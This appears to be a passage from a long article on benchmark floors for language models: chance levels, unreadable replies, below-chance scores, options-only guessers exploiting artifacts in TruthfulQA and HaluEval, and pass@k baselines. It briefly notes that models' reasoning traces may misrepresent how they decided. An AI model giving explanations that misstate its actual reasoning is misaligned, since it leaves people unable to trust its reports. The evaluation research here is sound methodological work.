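On a short test, the lower of two noisy scores tends to be low by luck. With 20 Yes items and 20 No items, the lower of a coin-flipper's two scores averages about 44%. The study's thousands of questions make this effect tiny, but they come from only 15 templates, and a model's answers within a template are far from independent. Qwen3:14B rejected one invalid inference every time when it concerned two people at the same event, but only 4% of the time when it concerned one person doing two things. If a program tossed one coin per template to decide whether to accept the inference, its overall accuracy would have a standard deviation of nearly 13 points, compared with the 0.4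 points that the binomial formula gives for 14,320 independent items.

### Replies that the scorer cannot read

Most benchmarks count a reply in the wrong format as an error, which can push a score below what guessing would earn. If a fraction u of a guesser's replies are in the wrong format, its expected score on items with k options falls from 1/k to (1 − u)/k.

The lowest scorer in the study of probability words, DeepSeek-R1:7B, got 20.2%. The scoring program couldn't classify 61.5% of its replies as Yes or No. A coin-flipper with as many unreadable replies would get about 19%. About 52% of DeepSeek's readable replies were right. The model was almost never right when the correct answer was No, so nearly all its readable answers must have been Yes.

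Unreadable replies can also make a model look like a guesser when it isn't quite one. Hasan and colleagues describe Llama3.1:8B, which scored 46.3%, as answering evenly but close to random. However, 14.3% of its replies were neither Yes nor No, and it was right on about 54% of the rest.

Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured how much a strict answer format can lower a score. They told models to put the final answer in a box, using mathematical markup, and scored every reply twice. Strict scoring accepted only answers in the required format, while content scoring also accepted correct answers in other forms.

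The difference was largest for some capable models. When Ariel and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-122B-A10B for only the final answer to school mathematics problems, the strict scorer couldn't parse 81.4% of its replies. Nearly all of these gave just the answer, without the box. The model scored 11.4% under strict scoring and 40.2% under content scoring. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of logic and language tasks, switching from strict to content scoring raised the median score of 28 other models from 30.5% to 58.8%. Many of these tasks offer a few fixed options, so a reader who saw only the strict scores might think some of the models were guessing.

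Lenient scoring could credit answers that a model never gave. To check for this, Ariel and colleagues had human raters read 215 replies that only content scoring had marked correct, and the raters agreed with 98.1% of the marks. Another remedy for format errors is to let the model choose only among the allowed answers. Hasan and colleagues did this for Qwen3:4B, which otherwise ignored the format in as many as 96% of its replies. The restriction doesn't push the model towards either answer.

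### What a score below the floor implies

A score slightly below the floor is usually bad luck. On 100 four-option items, a guesser answers 17 or fewer correctly about 4% of the time. If a model scores much lower and all its replies are readable, its answers must be related to the correct ones.

If a model scores below chance, someone could use its mistakes to score above chance. On a Yes/No test, reversing every reply of a model that scores 30% would give 70%. With k options and an accuracy of a, ruling out the model's choice and guessing among the others would score (1 − a)/(k − 1) on average. For a model that gets 10% on four-option items, that is 30%, five points above chance. Ruling out the model's choices wouldn't help if they had no connection with the correct answers.

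*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tests whether language models assign a higher probability to a sentence describing a possible event than to one describing an impossible event. The hardest comparisons pair an unlikely event with an impossible one whose words are closely related. An example would be "the letter was delivered by the astronaut" and "the letter was delivered by the stamp". Yi-1.5-9B was right on only 22.6% of these. The published scores are all multiples of 1/155, which suggests there were 155 comparisons. If so, the result is almost seven standard deviations below the 50% expected from guessing.

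Yi-1.5-9B evidently tends to pick sentences whose words go together, and the test exploited this by putting related words in the wrong sentence. The model scored 71.0% when both sentences had related words and 76.1% when neither did. It can therefore often distinguish an unlikely event from an impossible one, but word association overrides this when the two conflict.

A model that doesn't read the questions can also score below the uniform floor if the answer key is uneven. Always answering No on the made-up test's 40 Yes/No items earns 14 points, or 35%. Switching every answer to Yes would raise the score to 65%, but only because Yes is more common in the key.

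Both effects appear in one case from the probability-words study. Hasan and colleagues added questions that begin "Is it not correct that…?" or "Is it not valid to conclude that…?", and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 17.5% on them. Yes is correct for only 4 of the 15 templates in this form, so always answering Yes would score 26.7%, far below 50%. Sonnet answered Yes 84.5% of the time. Shuffling its answers among the questions would score about 34% on average, so the model did much worse than its preference for Yes can explain. When the same questions used "incorrect" or "invalid" instead of "not correct" or "not valid", it scored 78.5%. Most likely it could make the inferences but took "Is it not correct…?" as an invitation to agree, as many people would.

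The way designers select items can also create a relation between a model's answers and the key. For *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) asked linguists to write sentences in 30 languages, some with a grammatical error. They kept a sentence only if at least two of five models misjudged it. Three of the five misjudged a Finnish sentence with the wrong ending on the word for Thailand. Each language has 50 sentences with an error and 50 without.

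Imagine a program that judges sentences by an arbitrary rule, such as the number of letters. If the linguists kept only the sentences that it got wrong, it would score 0% on the finished test, although it knows no grammar. Burkert and colleagues required only two of the five models to fail, so the effect was milder. To measure it, they rescored the models on sentences that had qualified without help from a given company's model. Their scale runs from −1 for exactly reversed answers through 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect score. Relative to other models, Meta's gained 0.11 and those of DeepSeek and xAI gained 0.07. The best score on the benchmark is 0.36, so the selection cost these families a noticeable amount. (On the 100 sentences of a single language, a coin-flipper's score has a standard deviation of 0.10, so a slightly negative result there means little.)

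All of this applies to the uniform floor. A score below the constant-answer baseline, like some in GRIP, needs no such explanation, because a uniform guesser also scores below that baseline whenever the answer key is uneven.

### Why a score at the floor does not prove ignorance

A model's consistent mistakes can cancel out its knowledge, leaving its score at the guessing floor. Suppose it reliably gets 20% of four-option items right, picks a planted wrong answer on 60% and guesses on the rest. It would score 25% on average, the same as if it had guessed on every item.

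Something similar happened with one wording in the probability-words study. On questions that begin "Does it follow that…?" or "Does it not follow that…?", the nine models with the best weaker-side accuracy all scored between 50% and 53%. On the other four wordings, they scored between 56% and 100%. A model that treats the two questions as the same gives both the same answer and gets exactly one right, so it scores 50% even if its logic is perfect. The results for the negated questions alone fit this explanation. Gemma4:31B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 each scored at least 60 points lower on "Does it not follow…?" than on the other negated questions.

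The test may also be too short to detect what the model knows. A model that knows 5% of the answers and guesses the rest has an expected score of 28.75% on four-option items. On a 100-item test, it has only about a one in five chance of getting the 33 correct answers needed to distinguish it from a guesser at the 5% significance level. Raising that chance to four in five would take roughly 800 items.

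## How high is the floor for a guesser that reads the answer options but not the question?

The dummy models described so far treat the options as interchangeable letters or numbers. A guesser that reads the options can often do better without seeing the question. Suppose the four options are 12 km, 15 km, 18 km and "It depends on the current, which the map does not show". Many test-takers would choose the last one, because a test writer probably wouldn't have written it just to add a wrong answer.

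An options-only baseline is the score of a rule or model that sees the options but not the question. Unlike the chance level, it can vary on the same test, depending on how much the guesser can infer from the options. The guesser may be a one-line rule that picks the longest option, or a language model that knows the subject well.

### Where the test came from

*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to research on natural language inference, where a program reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues showed that a program given only the second sentence, the hypothesis, was right about 67% of the time on a standard dataset, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three labels. The people who wrote the hypotheses had left clues to the label in their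 wording, for instance by using "not" to make a contradiction. Poliak and colleagues extended the finding to ten datasets the same year.

*A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Li and colleagues, 2021) applied the same test to Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The paper calculated the probability Gopher assigned to each option without the question, and counted the most probable option as Gopher's answer. The table gives accuracy in percent.

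| Test | Chance level | Options only | With the question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HellaSwag (how a scene continues) | 25 | 57.0 | 79.1 |
| PIQA (how to do a practical task) | 50 | 73.2 | 80.5 |
| Social IQa (people's feelings and motives) | 33 | 36.3 | 50.2 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 50 | 50.8 | 71.1 |

On PIQA, Gopher scores only 7.3 points higher when it sees the task than when it sees only the two answers. Hoffmann and colleagues also tried always choosing the longest answer and always choosing the most common label. Both scored about the same as chance, so these simpler baselines would not have shown how well a model can score from the answers alone.

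The options-only score on HellaSwag rose with model size, from 25.8% at 44 million parameters to 57.0% for Gopher. Some of what looks like better common sense in larger models may therefore be better guessing. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend looking at the gap between the scores with and without the question, but later researchers disputed this proposal.

### TruthfulQA and the odd option out

TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. It was designed for models to answer in their own words, and many of its reference answers paraphrase one another to help with scoring. The multiple-choice version lists one correct answer with several wrong ones, which often repeat each other.

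*Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed how much a guesser can gain from reading only the answer options. The analysis, by Alex Turner (who writes as TurnTrout) and Mark Kurzeja, covers 256 of the TruthfulQA items and uses two rules.

The first rule eliminates any option that implies another. One question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is about, and two of the four options are smoking weed and smoking marijuana. If either were correct, the other would be too. Only one answer can be correct, so both must be wrong. The guesser can therefore narrow the choice to two options without knowing anything about the song.

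The second rule is to pick the option that differs most from the others. For a question about what happens if you stare at your reflection in a lake, five options describe some misfortune, such as drowning, and the correct one is that nothing happens.

| Guesser | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Uniform guesser | 22.4 |
| Eliminate where possible, otherwise guess | 57.1 |
| Always pick the odd option out | 73 |
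| Apply both rules and guess from the shorter list, in theory | 79.6 |
| The same procedure, run with Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66.6 |
| GPT-4 at its release, with the question | 60 |

The theoretical figures come from hand labelling. TurnTrout later acknowledged a logical flaw in the labels for the first rule, but nobody relabelled the items, so the elimination scores are probably a little too high, and the 79.6% may be too high as well. The 66.6% is more reliable because it comes from a program that ran without the questions.

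That program, however, relies on a language model. It uses Gemini 1.5 Pro to identify which options don't imply any others and which are the odd ones out, then picks at random from the shorter list. A few lines of code can find the longest option, but recognising that "weed" and "marijuana" mean the same thing takes a language model. The score therefore measures an ability to reason about options, not the knowledge of misconceptions that TruthfulQA is supposed to test.

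TruthfulQA's creators responded in January 2025 with a version that pairs each correct answer with a single wrong one, so a guesser can't look for the odd one out. They chose each wrong answer to express the relevant misconception and, where possible, to match the correct answer in format and length.

They also argued that models had not exploited the old version much. If the extra options had helped, capable models should have scored higher on the longer list than on the pairs, but nearly all scored lower. This comparison can rule out heavy use of the two rules but not moderate use, because random guessing also earns less on the longer list. A model that can answer half the questions and guesses the rest at random would score 75% on the pairs and about 61% on the longer list. If the rules raised its accuracy on the guessed half to 40%, it would score 70% on the longer list, still less than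 on the pairs.

### Six surface features

The two-option version has its own giveaways. Namjoo and colleagues took its 790 pairs, which contain 1,580 answers, and described each answer by six numbers:

- whether it opens with a negation such as "No"
- how many negations it contains
- how often it uses hedging words
- how many words it has
- how long its words are on average
- what share of its words are distinct

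They then fitted a logistic regression, a simple formula that weights and adds the six numbers, to tell true answers from false ones. It labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly on pairs not used in the fitting, where guessing would get 50%.

Most of this comes from negation. About 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones, and the word "nothing" occurs in 61 true answers and no false ones. Without the two negation features, accuracy drops to 58.2%. An even simpler guesser, which picks whichever answer opens with a negation and flips a coin if both or neither do, would score about 60%. That is the 50% expected from chance plus half the difference between 25% and 6%.

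The 68.9% is not quite a floor for the two-option test. The classifier labelled answers one at a time, while a test-taker sees both and knows that exactly one is true. A related figure gives a better idea of what the classifier would score on pairs. If you draw one true and one false answer at random, usually from different questions, the classifier rates the true one higher 71.5% of the time. (This measure is called AUC, and 50% means no ability to tell the two apart.)

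The negations arise partly because TruthfulQA asks about misconceptions, and the truthful reply to "Can you do X by doing Y?" is often no. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that in a general test of truthfulness, the wording of the options shouldn't reveal so much about which one is correct. A model that has learned only to choose negated answers would score well above chance.

To reduce the effect, they wrote a program that finds the pair whose two answers differ most in the direction the classifier exploits, removes it, refits the classifier and repeats. Once the AUC falls to 53%, the program puts back any removed pair that doesn't raise it again. This leaves 476 pairs, on which the classifier's accuracy is 52.2%.

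The cleaning removes more of some topics than others. It keeps only 1 of 10 items on politics and 3 of 16 on nutrition, but 14 of 16 on misquotations. It also changes the ranking of 14 models somewhat. Their ranks on the cleaned subset correlate at 0.915 with their ranks on the full test, compared with an average of 0.961 for random subsets of the same size. A correlation this low is not unusual, since 8% of the random subsets had a lower one.

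In a second experiment, Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write 131 new pairs in which the false answer has the typical features of a true one. A classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B and trained on all of TruthfulQA picked the true answer in 26.7% of these pairs. When trained on the cleaned subset instead, it got 45.0%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing. Of the nine classifiers built on language models, five improved with the cleaned subset by more than chance would explain.

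The 476 pairs are clean only with respect to these six features. True and false answers may still differ in other ways, which a classifier with access to the words might detect.

### HaluEval and the length of an answer

In HaluEval, a model must judge whether an answer is hallucinated, meaning that it contains invented information. In the question-answering part, the hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. In the same critique that examined TruthfulQA, a rule based only on length beats GPT-3.5 on all three parts of HaluEval.

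| Part of HaluEval | GPT-3.5 | Best length rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question answering | 62.6 | 93.3 |
| Dialogue | 72.4 | 82.6 |
| Summarisation | 58.5 | 67.4 |

The question-answering rule labels any answer longer than 27 characters as hallucinated. TurnTrout chose each rule's cut-off on the same data used to score it, which inflates its score, but only very slightly, because there is just one number to choose and there are thousands of answers.

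This is a clearer case than TruthfulQA because being long doesn't make an answer false, whereas negation has some connection with the truth about misconceptions. The rule also needs no language model, so its score is a floor in the same sense as the score from always giving the same answer.

The flaw also affects other tests. HaluBench, another hallucination benchmark, takes 10,000 of its 14,900 examples directly from HaluEval's question-answering part, with the original labels. On those examples, the six-feature classifier has an AUC of 97.1%. On the medical benchmark MedHallu, its AUC is 82.1%, and word count alone explains much less of that result, with an AUC of 71.0%.

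### Prompting a model and training one

Researchers can use a language model as the options-only guesser in two ways. They can show it the options and ask for its best guess, which measures how well that model guesses without training on the benchmark. Or they can first train it on many sets of options with the correct answers marked, which measures how much the options reveal to a guesser trained on the benchmark.

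Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, took the first approach with four models and three benchmarks. The prompt gave 5 to 25 solved examples, each with the options and the correct letter but no question. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than always giving the most common answer. The highest score was 58.5%, from LLaMA-2 70B on HellaSwag, where people wrote the correct endings and a model wrote the wrong ones.

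They also tested whether the models had memorised the items by showing each question with the correct answer in all four option slots. Only a model that had seen the item before could know the right letter, and scores hardly rose above the most-common-answer baseline. In another test, the models judged each option separately as true or false. On the science test ARC and on MMLU, they scored lower this way than when they saw the four options together, so they were evidently comparing the options as well as judging each one.

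Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, took the second approach. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. Where a benchmark had no training set, they trained the model on half of the test set and scored it on the other half. The last column removes the share expected from lucky guesses. All figures are percentages.

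| Benchmark | Chance level | Trained options-only score | Adjusted for chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA, two-option version | 50 | 83 | 66 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 87 | 83 |
| GoldenSwag | 25 | 93 | 91 |
| MMLU | 25 | 39 | 19 |
| MMLU-Pro | about 11 | 41 | 34 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34 | 27 |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 51 | 46 |

MMMU-Pro questions are about images, and the classifier received neither the image nor the question. On MMLU-Pro, the same Qwen3-4B scored 23% when prompted and 41% after training. The extra 18 points come from learning what correct options in this benchmark tend to look like, which a model new to the benchmark has had no chance to learn.

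GoldenSwag shows why prompting a model and training a classifier can give different results. It is a cleaned subset of HellaSwag, made partly because prompted models could score up to 70% on the original without seeing the question. Prompted models do worse on GoldenSwag, but the trained classifier scores 93%, up from 87% on HellaSwag. The cleaning removed cues that models use without training but left others that a classifier can learn.

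MMLU-Pro's extra options, which GPT-4-Turbo wrote, lowered the chance level but seem easier to tell from the correct answers. Adjusted for chance, the classifier scores 34% on MMLU-Pro and 19% on MMLU.

### Filtering out the items a model can guess

If a model can answer some items without seeing the question, one remedy is to delete them. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tried this on 11,990 four-option items from Ukraine's qualifying examination for appeal-court judges.

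Simple rules gain little from these options. Always answering A scores 28.9%, and picking the option with the most words scores 30.1%. Claude Haiku 4.5, shown only the options, in eight random orders, scored 38.3%. Its correct answers were concentrated in a minority of items. It got 1,419 items right in all eight orders, while random guessing would average less than one.

Ovcharov removed the items that Haiku got right at least five times out of eight, which left 8,128. Haiku scored 20.4% on these, below chance, as expected after removing the items it tended to get right. Without the question, GPT-5.6 still answered 51.5% of them correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3%.

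Llama 3.1 8B also scored above chance on the filtered items, at 29.2%, but mostly because it answered A 92% of the time and A is the most common correct letter. Random guesses with the same letter frequencies would score 28.7%. The same calculation gives 25.0% for GPT-5.6, so nearly all of its lead over chance comes from the content of the options.

Since the items and answers have been public since July 2024, the newer models could have memorised them. To check, Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked the model for its exact wording, which nobody could work out from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close in 8.6% of cases, but it guessed those items no better than the others, so memorisation doesn't seem to explain its score.

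The likelier explanation is legal knowledge. One item asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and its options include performing "minor everyday transactions" and "various everyday transactions". Someone who knows the civil code will recognise the first phrase as law and the second as an imitation, even without the question. A model that knows more law can do this more often, so filtering the items with a weaker model can't ensure that a stronger one won't guess the answers from the options.

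As a check on the method, Ovcharov ran the same test on GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 using Swiss law examinations from the LEXam benchmark. The options, such as "i and iii", refer to statements in the question, so they contain no law to recognise. Both models scored 22.8%, slightly below chance.

### Shortcut or skill?

Chandak and colleagues treat their scores as lower bounds on the share of items that can be solved without the question, since a better classifier might solve more. But the raw scores include lucky guesses, so they are too high to serve as lower bounds. On the two-option TruthfulQA, adjusting for guessing lowers the score from 83% to 66%, which is a better estimate, though the adjustment assumes that the classifier either solves an item or guesses blindly.

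In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models the answer options from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA without the questions and looked at how they reached their answers. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC. One of the researchers sorted 180 of the written reasoning traces on ARC by strategy. In some, the model relied on superficial cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. In others, it recalled facts, ruled out false statements or worked out what the question must have been.

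When the models inferred a question from the options, it matched the real one in 83% of cases on ARC and 77% on MMLU if they answered correctly, but in only 9% and 13% if they answered wrongly. The researchers conclude that answering correctly without the question often involves the skills the test is meant to measure, or harder ones.

These percentages don't show that inferring the question caused the correct answer. A model that has picked the right option for a bad reason can more easily write the right question, because it can work backward from that option. The traces may also misrepresent how the model decided. The study found them informative in several checks, including one in which GPT-5 predicted a model's choice from its trace more than 90% of the time, but a made-up justification could pass that check too.

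The reported rate at which models can recover the question is lower for medical examinations. *From Small to Large* (2026) compared twelve models and found that the strongest could reconstruct about 25% of the questions from the four options. However, this is a share of all the questions, not just those the models got right.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to sort items. Three strong models answer from the options alone and then guess the question. If most answer correctly, another model judges whether the guessed question means the same as the real one. The item counts as having a shortcut only if the two questions differ in meaning.

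One of their examples has the options Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might take a shortcut and choose the can because it is the only option that suggests a drink. Or it might notice that the other three are hard to dispose of, infer that the question is about recycling, and answer that question, which doesn't count as a shortcut.

On TruthfulQA, the models answered 83% of the items from the options alone, but only 6% of the items counted as having shortcuts. Many TruthfulQA answers restate the question, so a model given the option "No, water cannot be turned into wine" effectively has the question too and can answer it using knowledge about water and wine.

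The procedure can miss a shortcut if a model picks the odd option out and then writes a question to match. It can also report a shortcut that isn't there if a model guesses correctly by luck and its question is wrong. An item like the one about children's transactions could also count as a shortcut, because a model can recognise the correct legal phrase without knowing which question it answers. The judge, GPT-5, agreed with human labels on only 82% of a sample of 271 items, while always replying "no shortcut" would have agreed on 64%.

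The procedure also doesn't show that TruthfulQA's negations are harmless. A model can both recover the question and rely on a flat "No" on the same item, and the item will still pass.

Chandak and colleagues object even to skilful use of the options, because they want to know whether a model can produce an answer and not only recognise one. In their example, DeepSeek v3 chooses the correct option on an MMLU-Pro item but gives a wrong answer when it has to reply freely. Whether an options-only success is a flaw therefore depends partly on what the benchmark is meant to measure. Recognising the only true statement among four is decent evidence that a model knows the subject, but not that it can solve the stated problem.

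### Do models use the options this way when they can see the question?

A model that can answer from the options alone may still use the question when it has one. Balepur and Rudinger (2024) designed a test for this in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* They searched six commonsense datasets for pairs of questions whose correct answers could serve as each other's wrong options. For example, if the answer to one question is "the sun" and the answer to the other is "the rain", both questions offer those two options. A guesser that reads only the options can't tell the two questions apart. If it always picks "the sun", it gets exactly one of them right, so it can't score above 50% on the full set of 820 questions.

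If some models owed their high scores to the options, they should have fallen in the ranking on the new set, but none of the 12 models fell far. Agreement between the old and new rankings (1 means identical) was 0.88 with five solved examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten.

This shows that no model relied on the options much more than the others did. The ranking would also have stayed the same if all the models had relied on them equally, so we can't tell from this result how many points the options were worth.

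*BenchMarker* offers some evidence that models don't rely heavily on shortcuts. Across 12 benchmarks, ten models averaged 77% both on items with shortcuts and on items without them, and removing the shortcut items didn't change the models' ranking. If the models had relied heavily on shortcuts, they should have scored higher on the items that had them. The comparison isn't conclusive, because an item whose question is hard to infer may also be harder to answer.

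### Can an options-only score be subtracted like a chance level?

The floor adjustment assumes that a model scores at the floor on the items it doesn't know. An options-only score fits that assumption badly, because the items a model can answer from the options alone may be the same ones it can answer from the question.

The table gives Ovcharov's results, in percent, on the filtered items from the Ukrainian examination. The scores with the question come from a sample of about 400 items, and those without it from nearly all 8,128.

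| Model | With question | Options only | Difference | Adjusted for chance | Adjusted for options-only score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 | 95.8 | 51.5 | 44.3 | 94 | 91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.0 | 32.0 | 42.0 | 65 | 62 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.8 | 25.7 | 41.1 | 56 | 55 |

Subtracting the score without the question from the full score, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, makes the three models look almost equally good, although GPT-5.6 gets 29 more items right per hundred than DeepSeek R1. A model that scores 51.5% without the question can gain at most 48.5 points from seeing it. Dividing each model's gain by its maximum possible gain restores most of the gap between the models, but it's still unclear how to interpret the result.

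If GPT-5.6 either knows an answer or guesses at random, its scores imply that it can solve about 94% of the items when it sees the question and about 35% from the options alone. How many could it solve if the options contained no clues to the answer?

| Items that GPT-5.6 can solve from the options | Share it can solve by using the question |
| --- | --- |
| All of them are also solvable from the question | 94% |
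| They are unrelated to those solvable from the question | 91% |
| None of them are solvable from the question | 59% |

Subtracting the options-only score gives the middle row. That row is correct only if a model's success with the options alone is unrelated to its success with the question, which is unlikely when both depend on knowing the law. The first row is probably closer to the truth for this examination. Balepur and Rudinger reject simple subtraction for the same reason, arguing that a model that can answer without the question doesn't necessarily ignore the question when it is given.

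Scores from trained classifiers are even less suitable for subtraction. Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone before training and 41% after. Subtracting 41% from the score of a model that wasn't trained on the answers would probably remove points it earned in other ways. In an extreme case, on HaluEval, adjusting GPT-3.5's 62.6% for the length rule's 93.3% gives −458%, which shows only that GPT-3.5 wasn't using the rule.

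An options-only score is more useful when published beside the ordinary one, as Balepur and colleagues proposed in 2024. A model should beat the options-only score, ideally its own, before anyone credits it with using the question. In Balepur and colleagues' 2025 study of reasoning traces, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored nearly as well on SuperGPQA without the questions as with them when they had to answer immediately. The gaps between the two scores widened noticeably when the models could reason first.

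## What happens to the floor when a model gets many attempts?

Researchers often let a model attempt each item k times and report pass@k, the share of items with at least one correct attempt. This score makes sense when something can pick out the correct attempt, such as a program that runs the code a model has written. But a guesser also benefits from extra attempts, so the floor rises with k.

A guesser with a chance p of being right on each independent attempt misses k times in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Its expected pass@k on that item is therefore

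1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

On a four-option item, a uniform guesser has a 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%, chance of missing ten times in a row, so it has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. A guesser that never repeats an answer is certain to be right within four. Where the table gives two figures, the first is for independent guesses and the second is for guesses that never repeat.

| Answer format | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 10 attempts | 256 attempts |
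| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes/No | 50% | 94% / 100% | 99.9% / 100% | 100% |
| Four options | 25% | 68% / 100% | 94% / 100% | 100% |
| Ten options | 10% | 34% / 40% | 65% / 100% | 100% |
| Whole number from 0 to 999 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 22.6% / 25.6% |

A wide range of possible numeric answers protects well against a single guess, but 256 different guesses at such an item earn slightly more than one guess at a four-option item.

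A constant dummy gains nothing from extra attempts because it gives the same answer every time. The equivalent dummy for k attempts gives the k most common answers, one per attempt. On the made-up test of 100 items, four attempts let this dummy try every option on the 80 Yes/No and four-option items, so it gets them all right. The four most common numbers earn it another 6 to 9 points, for a total of at least 86, compared with 43 for the best constants.

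A knowledgeable model can score below the floor because pass@10 rewards varied answers as well as correct ones. A model that knows the answers to 80% of four-option items and repeats the same wrong answer on each of the others has a pass@10 of 80%, 14 points lower than a uniform guesser's.

Drawing exactly k replies gives a noisy estimate, so evaluators usually draw a larger number n and count the correct ones, c. They then calculate how often a random selection of k replies would include at least one correct one:

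1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies from n. If 2 of 10 replies are correct, a random selection of five includes at least one correct reply 78% of the time.

### Listing the common answers

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown's team reported that Pythia-160M, a very small language model, solved 0.27% of a sample of MATH competition problems on one attempt but 57% within 10,000 attempts. In *Keep Guessing?* (2024, published in 2025), Yona, Honovich and colleagues suggested that part of the gain comes from luck rather than from hidden abilities that repeated sampling brings out, because a few answers are correct for so many problems that a model making many guesses will often get one right.

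To test this, they built a dummy that ranks the answers in a benchmark's training set by frequency and submits the k most common ones for every problem. For MATH, the list begins 2, 1, 3, 6, 5. The dummy's pass@k is the share of test problems whose answer is among the first k entries in that list.

They compared this list with 13 models on 128 MATH problems, using up to 1,000 of the replies that Brown's team had collected for each problem. All eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, did worse than the list, while the five Llama 3 and Gemma models did better. With 1,000 attempts, the list solved 73% of the problems and Llama-3-70B solved 97%. Adjusted for the list's score, Llama-3-70B's result is 89%.

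For the first 100 attempts, counting upwards from 1 did about as well as guessing from the list of training-set answers. After that, the list did better because it includes common fractions and negative numbers.

Yona and colleagues also read ten solutions in which Pythia-12B reached the right final answer, and found wrong reasoning in nine. In one, the model reasoned incoherently about a problem involving two cyclists and arrived at 5, the fifth entry on the list. Stronger models can do much better. Brown's team checked 105 correct answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to easier school problems and found valid reasoning in over 90%.

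The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the dummy gives 1,000 different answers while a model that replies 1,000 times repeats many of its answers. A model that scores below the dummy may therefore still give individual replies that are better than guesses. A dummy that drew each answer at random, in proportion to its frequency in the training set, would also repeat answers, so it would be a fairer reference for a single model.

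### Ten samples, then guesses

The stronger models beat the list, but they may not need 1,000 attempts to do it. Yona and colleagues tested a mixed strategy that takes ten replies from the model and fills the remaining attempts with the most common training answers.

| MATH problems solved | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, all attempts from the model | 83% | 94% |
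| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ten replies and then the list | 83% | 87% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, all attempts from the model | 93% | 97% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, ten replies and then the list | 90% | 91% |

They conclude that models either know an answer or can't do much better than an informed guess. The 8B model's results at 100 attempts fit this well, because another 90 replies from the model raised the score no more than 90 guesses would.

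At 1,000 attempts, the evidence is weaker. The paper credits the mixed strategy with about 93% of the coverage gains, but this figure is the mixed strategy's final score divided by the model's, so it includes everything the model solved on its first try. Measured from the list's own 73%, the mixed strategy closes 18 of the 24 points between the list and the 70B model, or three quarters. It also leaves 9% of the problems unsolved, three times as many as the model alone, so continued sampling did find some answers that the list couldn't supply.

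On factual questions, the dummy did even better. The team took 128 questions from EntityQuestions, which asks about 24 kinds of fact, and made a separate list for each kind. With enough attempts, the lists overtook all four models tested: Gemini Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two sizes of Gemma 2. The mixed strategy beat the lists and the models.

The lists beat the models on the kinds of fact with the fewest different answers and lost on those with the most. The training set has only 52 different answers to questions about which position an athlete plays, so a short list covers nearly everything. For questions about who someone's child is, it has 9,608, and many test answers are not among them.

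### Does training widen or narrow what a model can solve?

These floors matter in a dispute about reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and a program rewards it for correct final answers. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training. The trained models scored higher on one attempt, but the original "base" models overtook them when both got tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The researchers concluded that this training often narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

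Guessing alone could produce the same pattern. On a four-option test with a balanced key, a model that picks a random letter every time and a model that always answers B both score 25% on one attempt. After 20 attempts, the first has answered 99.7% of the questions correctly at least once, while the second is still at 25%. Training that only made a guessing model repeat its answers would therefore look like a large loss of ability.

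Yue and colleagues took precautions against this. They removed multiple-choice questions from their visual tests and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model solved. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On the AIME competition, it had one for five of the six problems they could judge clearly. Pure guessing is therefore unlikely to explain most of these successes, although the samples are small.

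The evidence for these crossings is weaker than it looks in the graphs. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) re-tested nine publicly released models at the usual limits on reply length. Only one crossing passed the statistical test, and only narrowly. None passed after a correction for the number of tests. With longer replies and 1,060 new competition problems, two models with 1.5 billion parameters did cross, leading their base model by 7.6 and 11.4 points on one attempt but trailing it by about 2 points at 128 attempts. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no reliable loss.

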